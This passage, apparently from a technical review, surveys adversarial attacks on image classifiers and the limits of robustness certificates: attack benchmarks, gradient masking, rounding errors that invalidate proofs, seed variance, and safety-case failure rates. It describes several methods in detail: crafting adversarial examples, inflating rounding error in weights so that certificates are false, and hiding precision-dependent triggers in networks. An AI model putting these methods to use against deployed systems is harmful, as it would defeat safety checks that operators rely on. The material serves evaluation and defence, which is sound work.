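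DeepFool is much faster. It replaces the margin with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to where that approximation reaches zero, and repeats until the class changes. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) reports that this usually takes about three steps. With ten classes, that is about 60 forward and backward passes, and the total grows in proportion to the number of classes.

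DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it reaches, which may not be the closest. On the example network, it goes straight from a start at (0.1, 0) to (0.5, 0), which is at the true ℓ2 radius. But from a start at (0, 0.1), it reaches (0.45, 0.55), which is 0.71 from the input, 42 per cent more than the true radius.

A third method, DDN, alternates between taking gradient steps on a sphere around the input and resizing that sphere. It shrinks the sphere if it has found an adversarial example and enlarges it if not. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends this to other distances. Such a method can continue from (0.45, 0.55) and move along the boundary to the closer point (0.5, 0). It also avoids the repeated runs with different values of c.

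### Combining and ranking attacks

Attacks fail for different reasons, so running several and keeping the closest adversarial example gives a better upper bound than any one of them. AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein in 2020, combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one minimises the distance to the adversarial example, and one uses no gradients but makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. If none of the four succeeds on an image, running them can take several thousand evaluations of the network.

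The growing number of attacks has made their results harder to compare. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, point out that researchers test new attacks on different networks and with different amounts of computation. Even limiting every attack to the same number of rounds doesn't make the comparison fair, because some attacks use more passes through the network per round than others or restart several times.

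AttackBench counts every forward and backward pass and stops each attack at the same limit. It also keeps the closest adversarial example that an attack has found, whereas many programs return only the last one. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Only a few attacks consistently did better than the rest. Implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the code of some attacks contained a total of five programming errors. An attack may therefore fail because of a fault in its program rather than because the network is robust.

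The ranking uses a score between 0 and 1. For each image, AttackBench takes the shortest distance that any of the attacks has found. It then draws a curve of how accuracy falls as the permitted distance grows, both for these shortest distances and for the attack under test. The score is

(B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the best curve),

where B is the network's accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the distance at which the best curve reaches zero. Suppose the shortest distances for two images are 0.2 and 0.4, and an attack finds 0.3 and 0.4. B is 0.4, the two areas are 0.35 and 0.3, and the score is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5.

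This score compares attacks with one another, not with the maximum safe radius, so if every attack misses the closest adversarial example by the same amount, they all score 1.

### Comparing attacks with exact radii

Only an exact solver can show how close an attack comes to the true radius. Carlini and colleagues made this comparison for the Carlini–Wagner attack on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They took ten MNIST images and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong digits. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the solver finished 81 of the 90 cases in ℓ∞ distance. In those cases, the closest adversarial examples were on average 11.6 per cent nearer to the original image than those the attack had found. The average was the same for the network without adversarial training, but the solver finished only 38 cases.

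In many cases the reduction was 30 or 40 per cent, so the attack's distance was about 1.4 to 1.7 times the true one. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum, a point that no small change improves. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the true closest adversarial example, the attack found it. Random first steps did not help much. If the attack did badly when targeting one wrong digit, it often did badly with others on the same image.

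The largest comparison is by Marro and Lombardi, who used several attacks together. In their experiment with the exact solver MIPVerify, described earlier, they also ran seven attacks on each image and kept the closest adversarial example from any of them:

- the fast gradient sign method
- the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD
- PGD
- DeepFool
- the Carlini–Wagner attack
- the Brendel–Bethge attack, which moves along the decision boundary
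- uniform random noise

They then compared its ℓ∞ distance with the exact one.

| Result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,241 | 2,269 |
| Mean overestimate, thorough settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Mean overestimate, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Images with an error below 1/255, thorough settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Cases left out because the solver did not finish | 11.95% | 16.30% |

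With the faster settings, the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, and the thorough settings hardly improved the averages. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. Leaving out random noise and the fast gradient sign method barely changed how well the attack distances predicted the exact ones.

The errors were also consistent. On average over the networks, a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the exact distances. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10 per cent, the user could correct for the error, and the attack would be as useful as an exact method.

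These figures exclude the cases the solver could not finish. Such cases tend to have many unstable ReLUs, and the attacks may do worse on them because more linear pieces leave more room for local minima. The networks were also small, with at most 80,000 parameters, and nobody has made this comparison on networks with millions.

The results still support the earlier conclusion that the large gaps between certified and attack radii come more from loose proofs than from weak attacks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* reports similar gaps even for networks with random weights.

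### Small errors in distance, large errors in accuracy

An attack can estimate most radii well and still give a poor estimate of robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their exact solver on small convolutional MNIST networks, each trained to be provably robust at the radius in the first column. The next two columns show the share of all test images that were correctly classified but had an adversarial example within that radius.

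| ℓ∞ radius | Found by PGD | True share | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.3% | 14.4% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 22.9% | 43% |

At a radius of 0.4, PGD puts robust accuracy at 60.8 per cent, but the true figure is 51.0 per cent.

This is compatible with the small errors that Marro and Lombardi measured. Suppose an image has a maximum safe radius of 0.39 and an attack succeeds only from 0.41. The attack overestimates the radius by only 5 per cent, but it fails at 0.4, so the image is wrongly counted as robust at that distance. If many images have radii just below the tested value, small overestimates like this can make the measured robust accuracy much too high.

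Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD failed most often on images whose closest adversarial example is near the edge of the region being searched. They explain that, for these images, the attack tends to reach an adversarial example from only a small share of starting points. They also note that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that many adversarial examples lie just inside the radius used for testing. The network would then appear robust against PGD even though it isn't.

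### Searching through ReLU states

A ReLU network's gradient describes only the linear piece that contains the current point, so some attacks search neighbouring pieces instead. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) optimised the adversarial example directly on these pieces. Their attack beat the Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9 per cent.

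Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, built such a search into a complete verifier. It begins with the triangle relaxation, in which a ReLU's output a can be larger than the true value for its input z. The error is the smaller of a and a − z, and if all the errors are zero, the solution is a real adversarial example. The search proceeds as follows:

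1. Assume that each ReLU is either on or off, and solve a linear programme that makes the total error under this assumption as small as possible.
2. Switch the assumed state of one randomly chosen ReLU and solve again.
3. Keep the switch if the error falls. If it rises, keep the switch only with some probability, which lets the search escape from local minima.
4. Stop when the error reaches zero or after a set number of rejected switches. In the latter case, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and continues.

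AutoAttack first found an attack radius for 40 images on each of three MNIST networks. The verifier then tried to lower each radius in steps of 2 per cent, with a time limit of 30 minutes. It succeeded in 53.3 per cent of the 120 cases, with a median reduction of 22 per cent. The largest reduction was 58 per cent, so AutoAttack's radius in that case was at least 2.4 times the true one. The verifier searched only for examples in the wrong class that AutoAttack had reached, so a closer adversarial example may exist in another class.

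These errors are much larger than those in Marro and Lombardi's study. The networks had roughly 270,000 to 530,000 parameters, several times as many as Marro and Lombardi's largest. The attacks also differed. AutoAttack mainly tests a fixed radius, while the pool of seven included several minimum-distance attacks. The two studies don't show which of these differences contributes more to the larger errors.

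*Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) reports an even larger difference between two attacks. Its new attack treats the ReLUs' on-off states as variables to optimise along with the input. Adversarial training of an MNIST network had cut PGD's success rate from 96.78 to 4.92 per cent. The new attack succeeded 27.93 per cent of the time on the same retrained network, so testing with PGD alone would have made the network look far more robust than it was.

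### When the gradient misleads

An attack can also fail because the computer cannot calculate a useful gradient. Multiplying both class scores of the example network by 1,000 leaves the classes and the maximum safe radius unchanged, but the margin at (0, 0) becomes 1,000 and the cross-entropy loss there is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic, the loss and its gradient round to zero. At a half-width of 0.51, PGD then succeeds from about 6 per cent of random starts, down from 75 per cent.

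In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found the same problem in networks trained without any defence. One convolutional CIFAR-10 network seemed to classify 6.26 per cent of images correctly under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. When they changed the loss so that the attack aimed for the second most likely class, that share fell to 0.10 per cent. The new loss is large when the network is confident, so its gradient does not vanish.

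The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids the problem by using the margin instead of the cross-entropy. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect.

ReLUs that switch on or off during a step cause a second kind of error, because the gradient does not reflect the switch. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's networks, a single step of 8/255 switched 7.7 per cent of the ReLUs. It also changed which input was the largest in 20.6 per cent of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. The usual remedy is to run the network unchanged but compute the gradient as if each ReLU were a smooth curve. On the example network, this gives a nonzero gradient at (0, 0) and throughout the left-hand quarter of the box. PGD then succeeds from every starting point once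 the radius exceeds 1/2.

Some networks take more rounds to attack successfully. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. After five rounds of PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, its accuracy was 7.11 per cent, compared with 0.12 per cent for a network without the penalty. After 100 rounds, the penalised network's accuracy was below 0.1 per cent. A researcher who stopped after five rounds might have concluded that the penalty made the network more robust. Stopping early is more tempting with large networks, because each round takes longer.

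### Defences that failed against better attacks

Defensive distillation, published in 2016, trained a network with its scores divided by a large constant and then removed the division. The scores became very large, the loss fell almost to zero, and gradient attacks stopped working. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence the same year. It had masked the network's gradients, much as multiplying the scores by 1,000 did in the example network, but had hardly made the network more robust.

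Many later defences failed too. Researchers soon broke more than half of those accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, according to Carlini and colleagues. Marro and Lombardi list other broken defences, including programs designed to detect adversarial examples and combinations of several weak defences. One defence, MagNet, used a model of what genuine images look like. Carlini and Wagner defeated it by searching for misclassified images that also fit that model.

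The attack on MagNet was adaptive, meaning that it was designed for that defence. A standard set of attacks can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack exploits, so judging each new kind of defence may require a new attack. Marro and Lombardi add that an attacker can study the finished network and concentrate on one input, while the defender has to protect many inputs without losing much accuracy.

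Two simple checks can reveal masked gradients. An attack that uses the network's weights should do at least as well as one that doesn't, and accuracy under attack should fall to the level of guessing once the radius is large enough. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so if a network still seems accurate there, the attack is faulty. Passing both checks does not prove that the attack is good.

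Adversarial training has held up much better. Carlini and colleagues used exact distances to test whether it had moved adversarial examples further away or only made them harder to find. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both the original and the retrained network, the mean ℓ∞ distance rose 4.2-fold, from 0.039 to 0.165. Because these distances are exact, no future attack can find closer adversarial examples in these cases, but the proof covers only them, on a very small network.

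### Why a good average is not enough for one image

The maximum safe radius is defined for a single input, and an attack's average error across many inputs does not bound its error on that one. The flawed version of the example network has a tiny disc of class B near the input, which cuts the maximum safe radius to 0.09. The disc does not affect the gradient outside it. In a box of half-width 0.4, PGD finds the disc from at most about three starts in 1,000. An attack that misses it estimates the radius at about 0.5, more than five times the true value. If the attack had no error on 99 other images, its average overestimate across all 100 would still be under 5 per cent.

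Brau, Rossolini and colleagues point out that attacks such as DeepFool and DDN give no bound on the error for an individual input. Their method follows the gradient in a straight line from the input to the decision boundary. They proved a limit on its error for inputs within some distance σ of the boundary, if the network is smooth enough. A ReLU network has kinks, so it does not meet this condition everywhere. They also had to estimate σ by experiment, so on a real network the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

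Marro and Lombardi propose using attacks to screen inputs while a network is in use. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on each new input and flags the input if the attack finds a different class within a distance ε. With an exact attack, the method is guaranteed to flag any image that someone has moved across the decision boundary by less than ε, because the original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different class.

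An ordinary attack's flag still proves that another class is nearby, but an unflagged input may also be unsafe. Correcting for the attack's average error would catch more unsafe inputs, and a larger correction could cover most of the errors seen in a test sample. However, such a correction relies on new inputs being like those in the sample, and an adversary can look for the rare inputs on which the screening attack fails.

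## What can go wrong with a certificate?

A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those an attack would miss. But it describes a mathematical model of one trained network. The program that people run may compute slightly different scores, and a retrained copy may have a different radius. The certified class may also be wrong, or the real danger may be something other than a small change to the input values.

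### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The processor rounds the result of each addition or multiplication to the nearest number it can store. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors can add up over a network's many operations, and subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can leave a result that is mostly rounding error.

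Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the 32-bit format can store only even whole numbers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Suppose a program for the example network computes class A's constant score of 1 as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In exact arithmetic the score is still 1, and a verifier can prove that the radius at (0, 0) is 1/2. In 32-bit arithmetic, class A scores 0. The margin at (0, 0) is then zero, and any step to the right puts the input in class B, so the program's maximum safe radius is zero. The radius is 1/2 again on a machine that uses 64-bit numbers or adds the terms in another order.

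No programmer would write the score this way by accident, but most verifiers would not detect a deliberate case. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can also break certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. They attacked certificates from the exact solver MIPVerify for adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks:

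1. Darken a test image until the solver can only just prove it safe. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the solver to find the input in the certified region with the lowest margin, which is now close to zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that input. Keep those that lower the margin computed by the actual program, and stop when it falls below zero.

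They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. A fast GPU method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. In the other cases, step 2 left too large a margin to overcome, either because the solver ran out of time or because its rounding differed from the program's.

The experiment shows that false certificates exist but not that they are common, because the darkened images lie at the limit of what the solver can prove. Looser methods leave a wider margin for error. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones.

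Murray measured how much rounding affects certificates. The certifier divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, using exact fractions, and its code has a formal proof of correctness. A search on three ordinary image classifiers found false certificates at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but none for any test image at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. For such networks, rounding hardly affects the measured radius.

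An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers leave too few digits to represent the signal accurately. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On a CIFAR-10 network, the same method made at least 7.9 per cent of the certificates false. Rounding is therefore a serious concern when verifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

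### Counterexamples that change with the hardware

The organisers of VNN-COMP check each reported counterexample by running the network on it. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found for the first time that some counterexamples worked on the hardware where a verifier had found them but not on the machine used for checking. They therefore also scored the contest under the looser rule mentioned earlier, which accepts counterexamples that narrowly miss a violation.

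| Verifier | Incorrect results, strict rule | Incorrect results, looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

Most of the errors came from the sampling program SobolBox. The other six verifiers together gave about 11,700 answers, with 7 incorrect results under the strict rule and 58 under the looser one. These counts include violations reported without a valid counterexample.

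The 51 additional errors under the looser rule are all "safe" answers that conflict with a near miss. Some of these answers may be correct in exact arithmetic. But the strict count may be too low, because the organisers usually learn that a "safe" answer is wrong only when another verifier finds a counterexample.

Benchmarks with known answers can reveal errors that all verifiers share. SoundnessBench, for example, contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find, so a "safe" answer probably means the verifier has a bug. Kaulen and colleagues plan to explore using such answers to score future contests.

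Another approach is to verify the program itself rather than the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) assembles 912 verification problems written in C, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One concerns SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.9374999 at about x = 15.000003.

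With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, eight general-purpose software verifiers answered an average of 11 per cent of these problems correctly and 3 per cent incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. They solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers but less than 10 per cent in every category of whole networks. Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms; in the other ten, the verifiers reported faulty code as safe. These tools are not neural network verifiers, so the 3 per cent figure is not evidence about the error rate of a program such as α,β-CROWN. The results do show that checking the code directly is not yet a practical substitute.

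### Rounding outwards and checking the proof

To keep their own rounding errors from making a bound too optimistic, verifiers commonly use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that the resulting range may still not contain the deployed program's output. For example, if the verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, no rounding occurs and its range contains only the number 1, but a program that adds the terms in another order can return 0.

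Szász and colleagues hid triggers based on such sums in an MNIST network. The altered networks classified 98.11 per cent of images correctly in normal conditions and 0.11 per cent when triggered. One trigger caused this drop when the same software on the same GPU processed images singly instead of in batches of ten. All of the verifiers tested detected that trigger. None detected a trigger that depended on the number format or one that depended on a rare order of additions, although the latter never fired in the eight environments tested.

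Claiming a slightly smaller radius than the verifier proved does not solve the problem either. Jia and Rinard warn that this gives no guarantee. In the example above, the radius falls from 1/2 to zero, so no small reduction would be enough.

Murray's method instead bounds the rounding error itself. It computes a number e such that rounding cannot reduce the difference between two margins in the region by more than e, and certifies a radius r only if

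m(x) > L·r + e,

where L is the Lipschitz constant in real arithmetic. The method rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had shown to be false, and it takes only milliseconds per input. On MNIST, accounting for rounding lowered certified accuracy from 95.4 to 95.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0 to 17.0 per cent, though measuring the network's rounding errors with a 64-bit run raised this to 27.5 per cent. With 16-bit numbers, which many hardware accelerators use for speed, the method certified nothing. The theory also does not yet cover operations that particular hardware combines or computes in its own way.

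Jia and Rinard suggest another remedy, which is to restrict a network's weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, a program can remove all numerical error by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value. The verifier and the deployed network then compute exactly the same values, but researchers know less about training and verifying such networks.

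A verifier may also contain ordinary programming errors. Proving a large, heavily optimised program correct is rarely feasible, so *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that verifiers output proofs that a much simpler program can check. This checker can confirm a counterexample just by running the network, but it needs a record of every case to confirm a "safe" answer from branch and bound.

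At a radius of 0.4, such a record for the example network would list two splits and the three cases they produce. For each case, it would give the constraints that add up to a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and repeats the additions. On larger networks, the record can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks the record by removing steps that the final proof does not need.

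*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a handful of verifiers can produce proofs. The verifier it presents writes proofs in a standard format that an independent program can check. The VNN-COMP organisers hope eventually to require proofs for all "safe" answers. A checked proof guards against bugs in the verifier, but not against rounding in the deployed network if the proof assumes real-number arithmetic.

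### The same training, a different result

A certificate covers one set of weights. Training begins from random weights and processes the data in random order, so retraining with a different random seed gives a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, allowing five minutes per image.

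The ten networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The share of images certified varied far more:

| ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The share certified differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and worst networks. Measuring at a fixed radius makes such differences look especially large, because the mean share certified falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in radius. A difference of 29 points may therefore correspond to only about 0.001 in the typical radius, or a seventh of its value. Some of the variation may also come from queries that timed out.

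Ten networks are too few to measure the spread precisely. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation at 0.007 could be as low as 20 points, which is still very large. A more important limitation is that Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to enlarge the radius or make it easier to prove. They compare the spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, the largest of which is 9.85 points, and conclude that such improvements are unconvincing without confidence intervals. But most certified-robustness methods train networks specifically for robustness, which may make their results vary less with the seed, and the experiment did not test this.

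Choosing the best seed may not help on new images. Le and Cao split their 100 images into halves and compared how the networks ranked on each. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on photographs of Mars, which the networks had to classify by whether they showed frost. With only 50 images in each half, chance could explain much of the weaker correlation. These results don't invalidate a certificate for a particular network and image, but the radii have to be measured again after retraining.

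A certificate also covers only the input that the verifier examined. For new inputs, the useful figure is certified accuracy on a random test sample. Mangal and colleagues proved that, if the correct class never changes within the radius, certified accuracy over all inputs is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against any attacker who stays within that radius. A standard inequality bounds the sampling error. With 95 per cent confidence, certified accuracy over all inputs is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured figure for 10,000 test images, and at most 12 points below it for 100.

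### A certificate for the wrong class

A certificate can cover a wrong answer as well as a right one, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) consider what this means for security in *Position*. Researchers often describe a certified radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the input is genuine and that the network has classified it correctly. In use, the correct class is unknown, and the input may already be an adversarial example. If it is, the radius bounds the distance from that input to the nearest one that the network assigns to a different class, which may be the correct class.

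A verifier can certify an adversarial example at a larger radius than the genuine input. Suppose the genuine input to the example network is (0.4, 0), where the correct class is A and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1. An attacker changes it to (0.7, 0), which the network puts in class B. The nearest point of class A is 0.2 away, so a verifier can certify the attacked input at twice the genuine input's radius. Adversarial examples often lie close to the decision boundary and so tend to have small radii, but Cullen and colleagues stress that this is only a rule of thumb.

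They conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input, which is true if the attacker can make changes of any size. If attackers can change an input by at most ε, a system can rule out a successful attack by accepting only inputs that it can certify at a radius of ε, since the genuine input then lies inside the certified region. Mangal and colleagues describe this as certification at inference time. It resembles the screening method Counter-Attack but uses a proof instead of an attack.

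In the example, the attacker moved the input by 0.3. A system that required a certified radius of 0.3 would reject (0.7, 0), but also the genuine input (0.4, 0). An attacker could exploit this by making the system reject many inputs. The check also cannot correct mistakes on genuine inputs, so if the network misclassifies the original, it may give the attacked input the same wrong class. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate ensures a constant prediction against a suitably limited attacker, but they object that this is a much weaker promise than the word "guarantee" suggests.

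Certificates can also help attackers. Someone who knows an input's certified radius can skip the region inside it and search further out. One recommendation is to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the network. This helps less when attackers have the network's weights, because they can often compute the certificates themselves.

Cullen and colleagues also respond to the argument that any protection is better than none, saying that people who believe a network is guaranteed safe may neglect other defences. They warn of "security theater". They support this prediction about behaviour mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. Stating the norm, radius and assumptions alongside each certificate would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and they call for something similar.

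### Hazards outside the radius

Many changes that leave an image's meaning intact are large in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance. If a white stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways on a black background, 40 pixels switch between black and white. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is 6.3, far beyond the radii that verifiers usually certify on MNIST. Attackers have also fooled classifiers with patches on stop signs and specially printed glasses and T-shirts, without needing to keep their changes small.

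Mangal and colleagues note that critics consider the usual model of an attacker too weak, because real attackers do not respect a limit on distance, and also too strong, because it lets attackers set every pixel exactly as they like. They defend the model as a minimum requirement, since a change too small for a person to notice should not change the class, whatever else the network has to withstand.

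They also argue that methods developed for small pixel changes carry over to other kinds of change. A verifier can restrict an image's angle of rotation to a range, even though the rotated images do not form a ball around the original. Because the angle is a single number, its range is easy to split into smaller ones. The verifier still has to bound how every pixel changes with the angle, which can be difficult.

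Two VNN-COMP benchmarks take this approach. One tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. Kaulen and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements covered, which are much smaller than a real robot's. The other puts a generative network that produces distorted digits in front of an MNIST classifier. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted settings, but it covers real distortions only as well as the generator imitates them.

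Mangal and colleagues also cite studies in which robustness to small pixel changes was associated with robustness to other changes, better transfer to new tasks and more interpretable decisions. These findings are reasons to train for robustness, but a certificate still covers only changes within its radius.

If robustness to small input changes is a minimum requirement, certifying it is not pointless. Meeting the requirement does not show that a network is safe, though, and Mangal and colleagues do not claim that it does. The requirement may even be too strict where only random noise is likely.

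A broader certificate would need a precise definition of which images mean the same thing to a person, and Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can write one down. Using a second neural network to compare images may not solve this, because an attacker might fool both networks at once. Verifiers can therefore cover only hazards that someone can describe mathematically, such as a limited rotation or a change in brightness.

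## Which approach suits a safety-critical deployment?

Regulators judge a whole system, such as an aircraft or a car, and often express how safe it must be as a failure rate, which a certified radius does not measure. How much a certified radius adds to the case for a system's safety depends on the size of the network, how precisely engineers can describe its inputs, and what the rest of the system does when the network is wrong.

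### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It needs a tolerable failure rate, an operating range, and evidence that the system stays within that rate throughout the range. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the operating range could be a set of limits on distance, speed and heading. For a network that reads camera images, it would have to cover all the weather, lighting and objects the camera may record.

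The best-known target, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. The official figure excluded software faults, but they argue that software should not be exempt when engineers quantify other risks.

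If a system has a backup, its network can fail more often than the system can. Suppose a dangerous encounter occurs once in 10,000 flight hours, and the backup resolves 999 of every 1,000 encounters that the network gets wrong. The network can then fail in one encounter out of 100, and the system will still have only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, about 300 random encounters without a failure are enough to show at 95 per cent confidence that the network meets this rate. Without the backup, the test would need about 300,000 encounters. The calculation holds only if the backup is this reliable in the encounters where the network fails.

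### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Testing a system directly against such a target would take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

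A long run without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no other evidence, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of lasting a billion more.

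Repairs weaken the evidence further, because they may introduce new faults. This is a particular problem for neural networks, since retraining can change every weight. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy but very different certified radii, so test results for one network are weak evidence about its retrained successor.

A small network can at least run much faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that handles ten inputs a second must fail on no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 10¹⁵ samples without a failure. An ACAS Xu network needs roughly 27,000 arithmetic operations per input, so a graphics processor that sustains ten trillion operations a second could run all the samples in about a month.

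But the samples would have to match real operation, including its rarest situations, and a program would have to check every answer. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results apply to real use only if the test cases are statistically representative, and that the same software can be far less reliable in another environment.

### From radii to a failure rate

Radii around test inputs do not fill this gap. The best certified accuracy on MNIST mentioned earlier was 94 per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Even if no disturbance exceeds that radius, the proofs do not rule out failures on 6 per cent of inputs, about 20 trillion times the rate in Butler and Finelli's example. The true rate may be much lower, but the certificates don't prove it.

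A failure rate also requires an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the inputs the system will meet in use. Divide the operating range into cells, and let P_i be the probability that an input falls in cell i and f_i the probability that the network fails on an input from that cell. The failure probability per input is then

Σ P_i f_i.

If a verifier proves that the network gives the correct class throughout a cell, f_i is zero there. In an undecided cell, f_i could be as high as 1. The total probability of the undecided cells is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability.

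Suppose the example network's inputs vary around (0, 0) with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, and A is always the correct class. Each method proves one box safe, and everything outside the box counts as undecided.

| Method | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.250 | 2.5% |
| CROWN | 0.333 | 0.17% |
| Exact verification | 0.500 | 1.1 in a million |

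The true failure probability is 0.29 in a million. Doubling the certified radius lowers the bound by a factor of more than 20,000, so tightness matters far more here than it would seem from the radii. The profile matters just as much, because the bound from exact verification rises to 127 in a million if the standard deviation is really 0.125.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues used a sum of this kind in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). They estimated the failure probability within each cell statistically instead of proving it to be zero. This extends the method to networks that verifiers cannot handle, but the result is an estimate rather than a bound.

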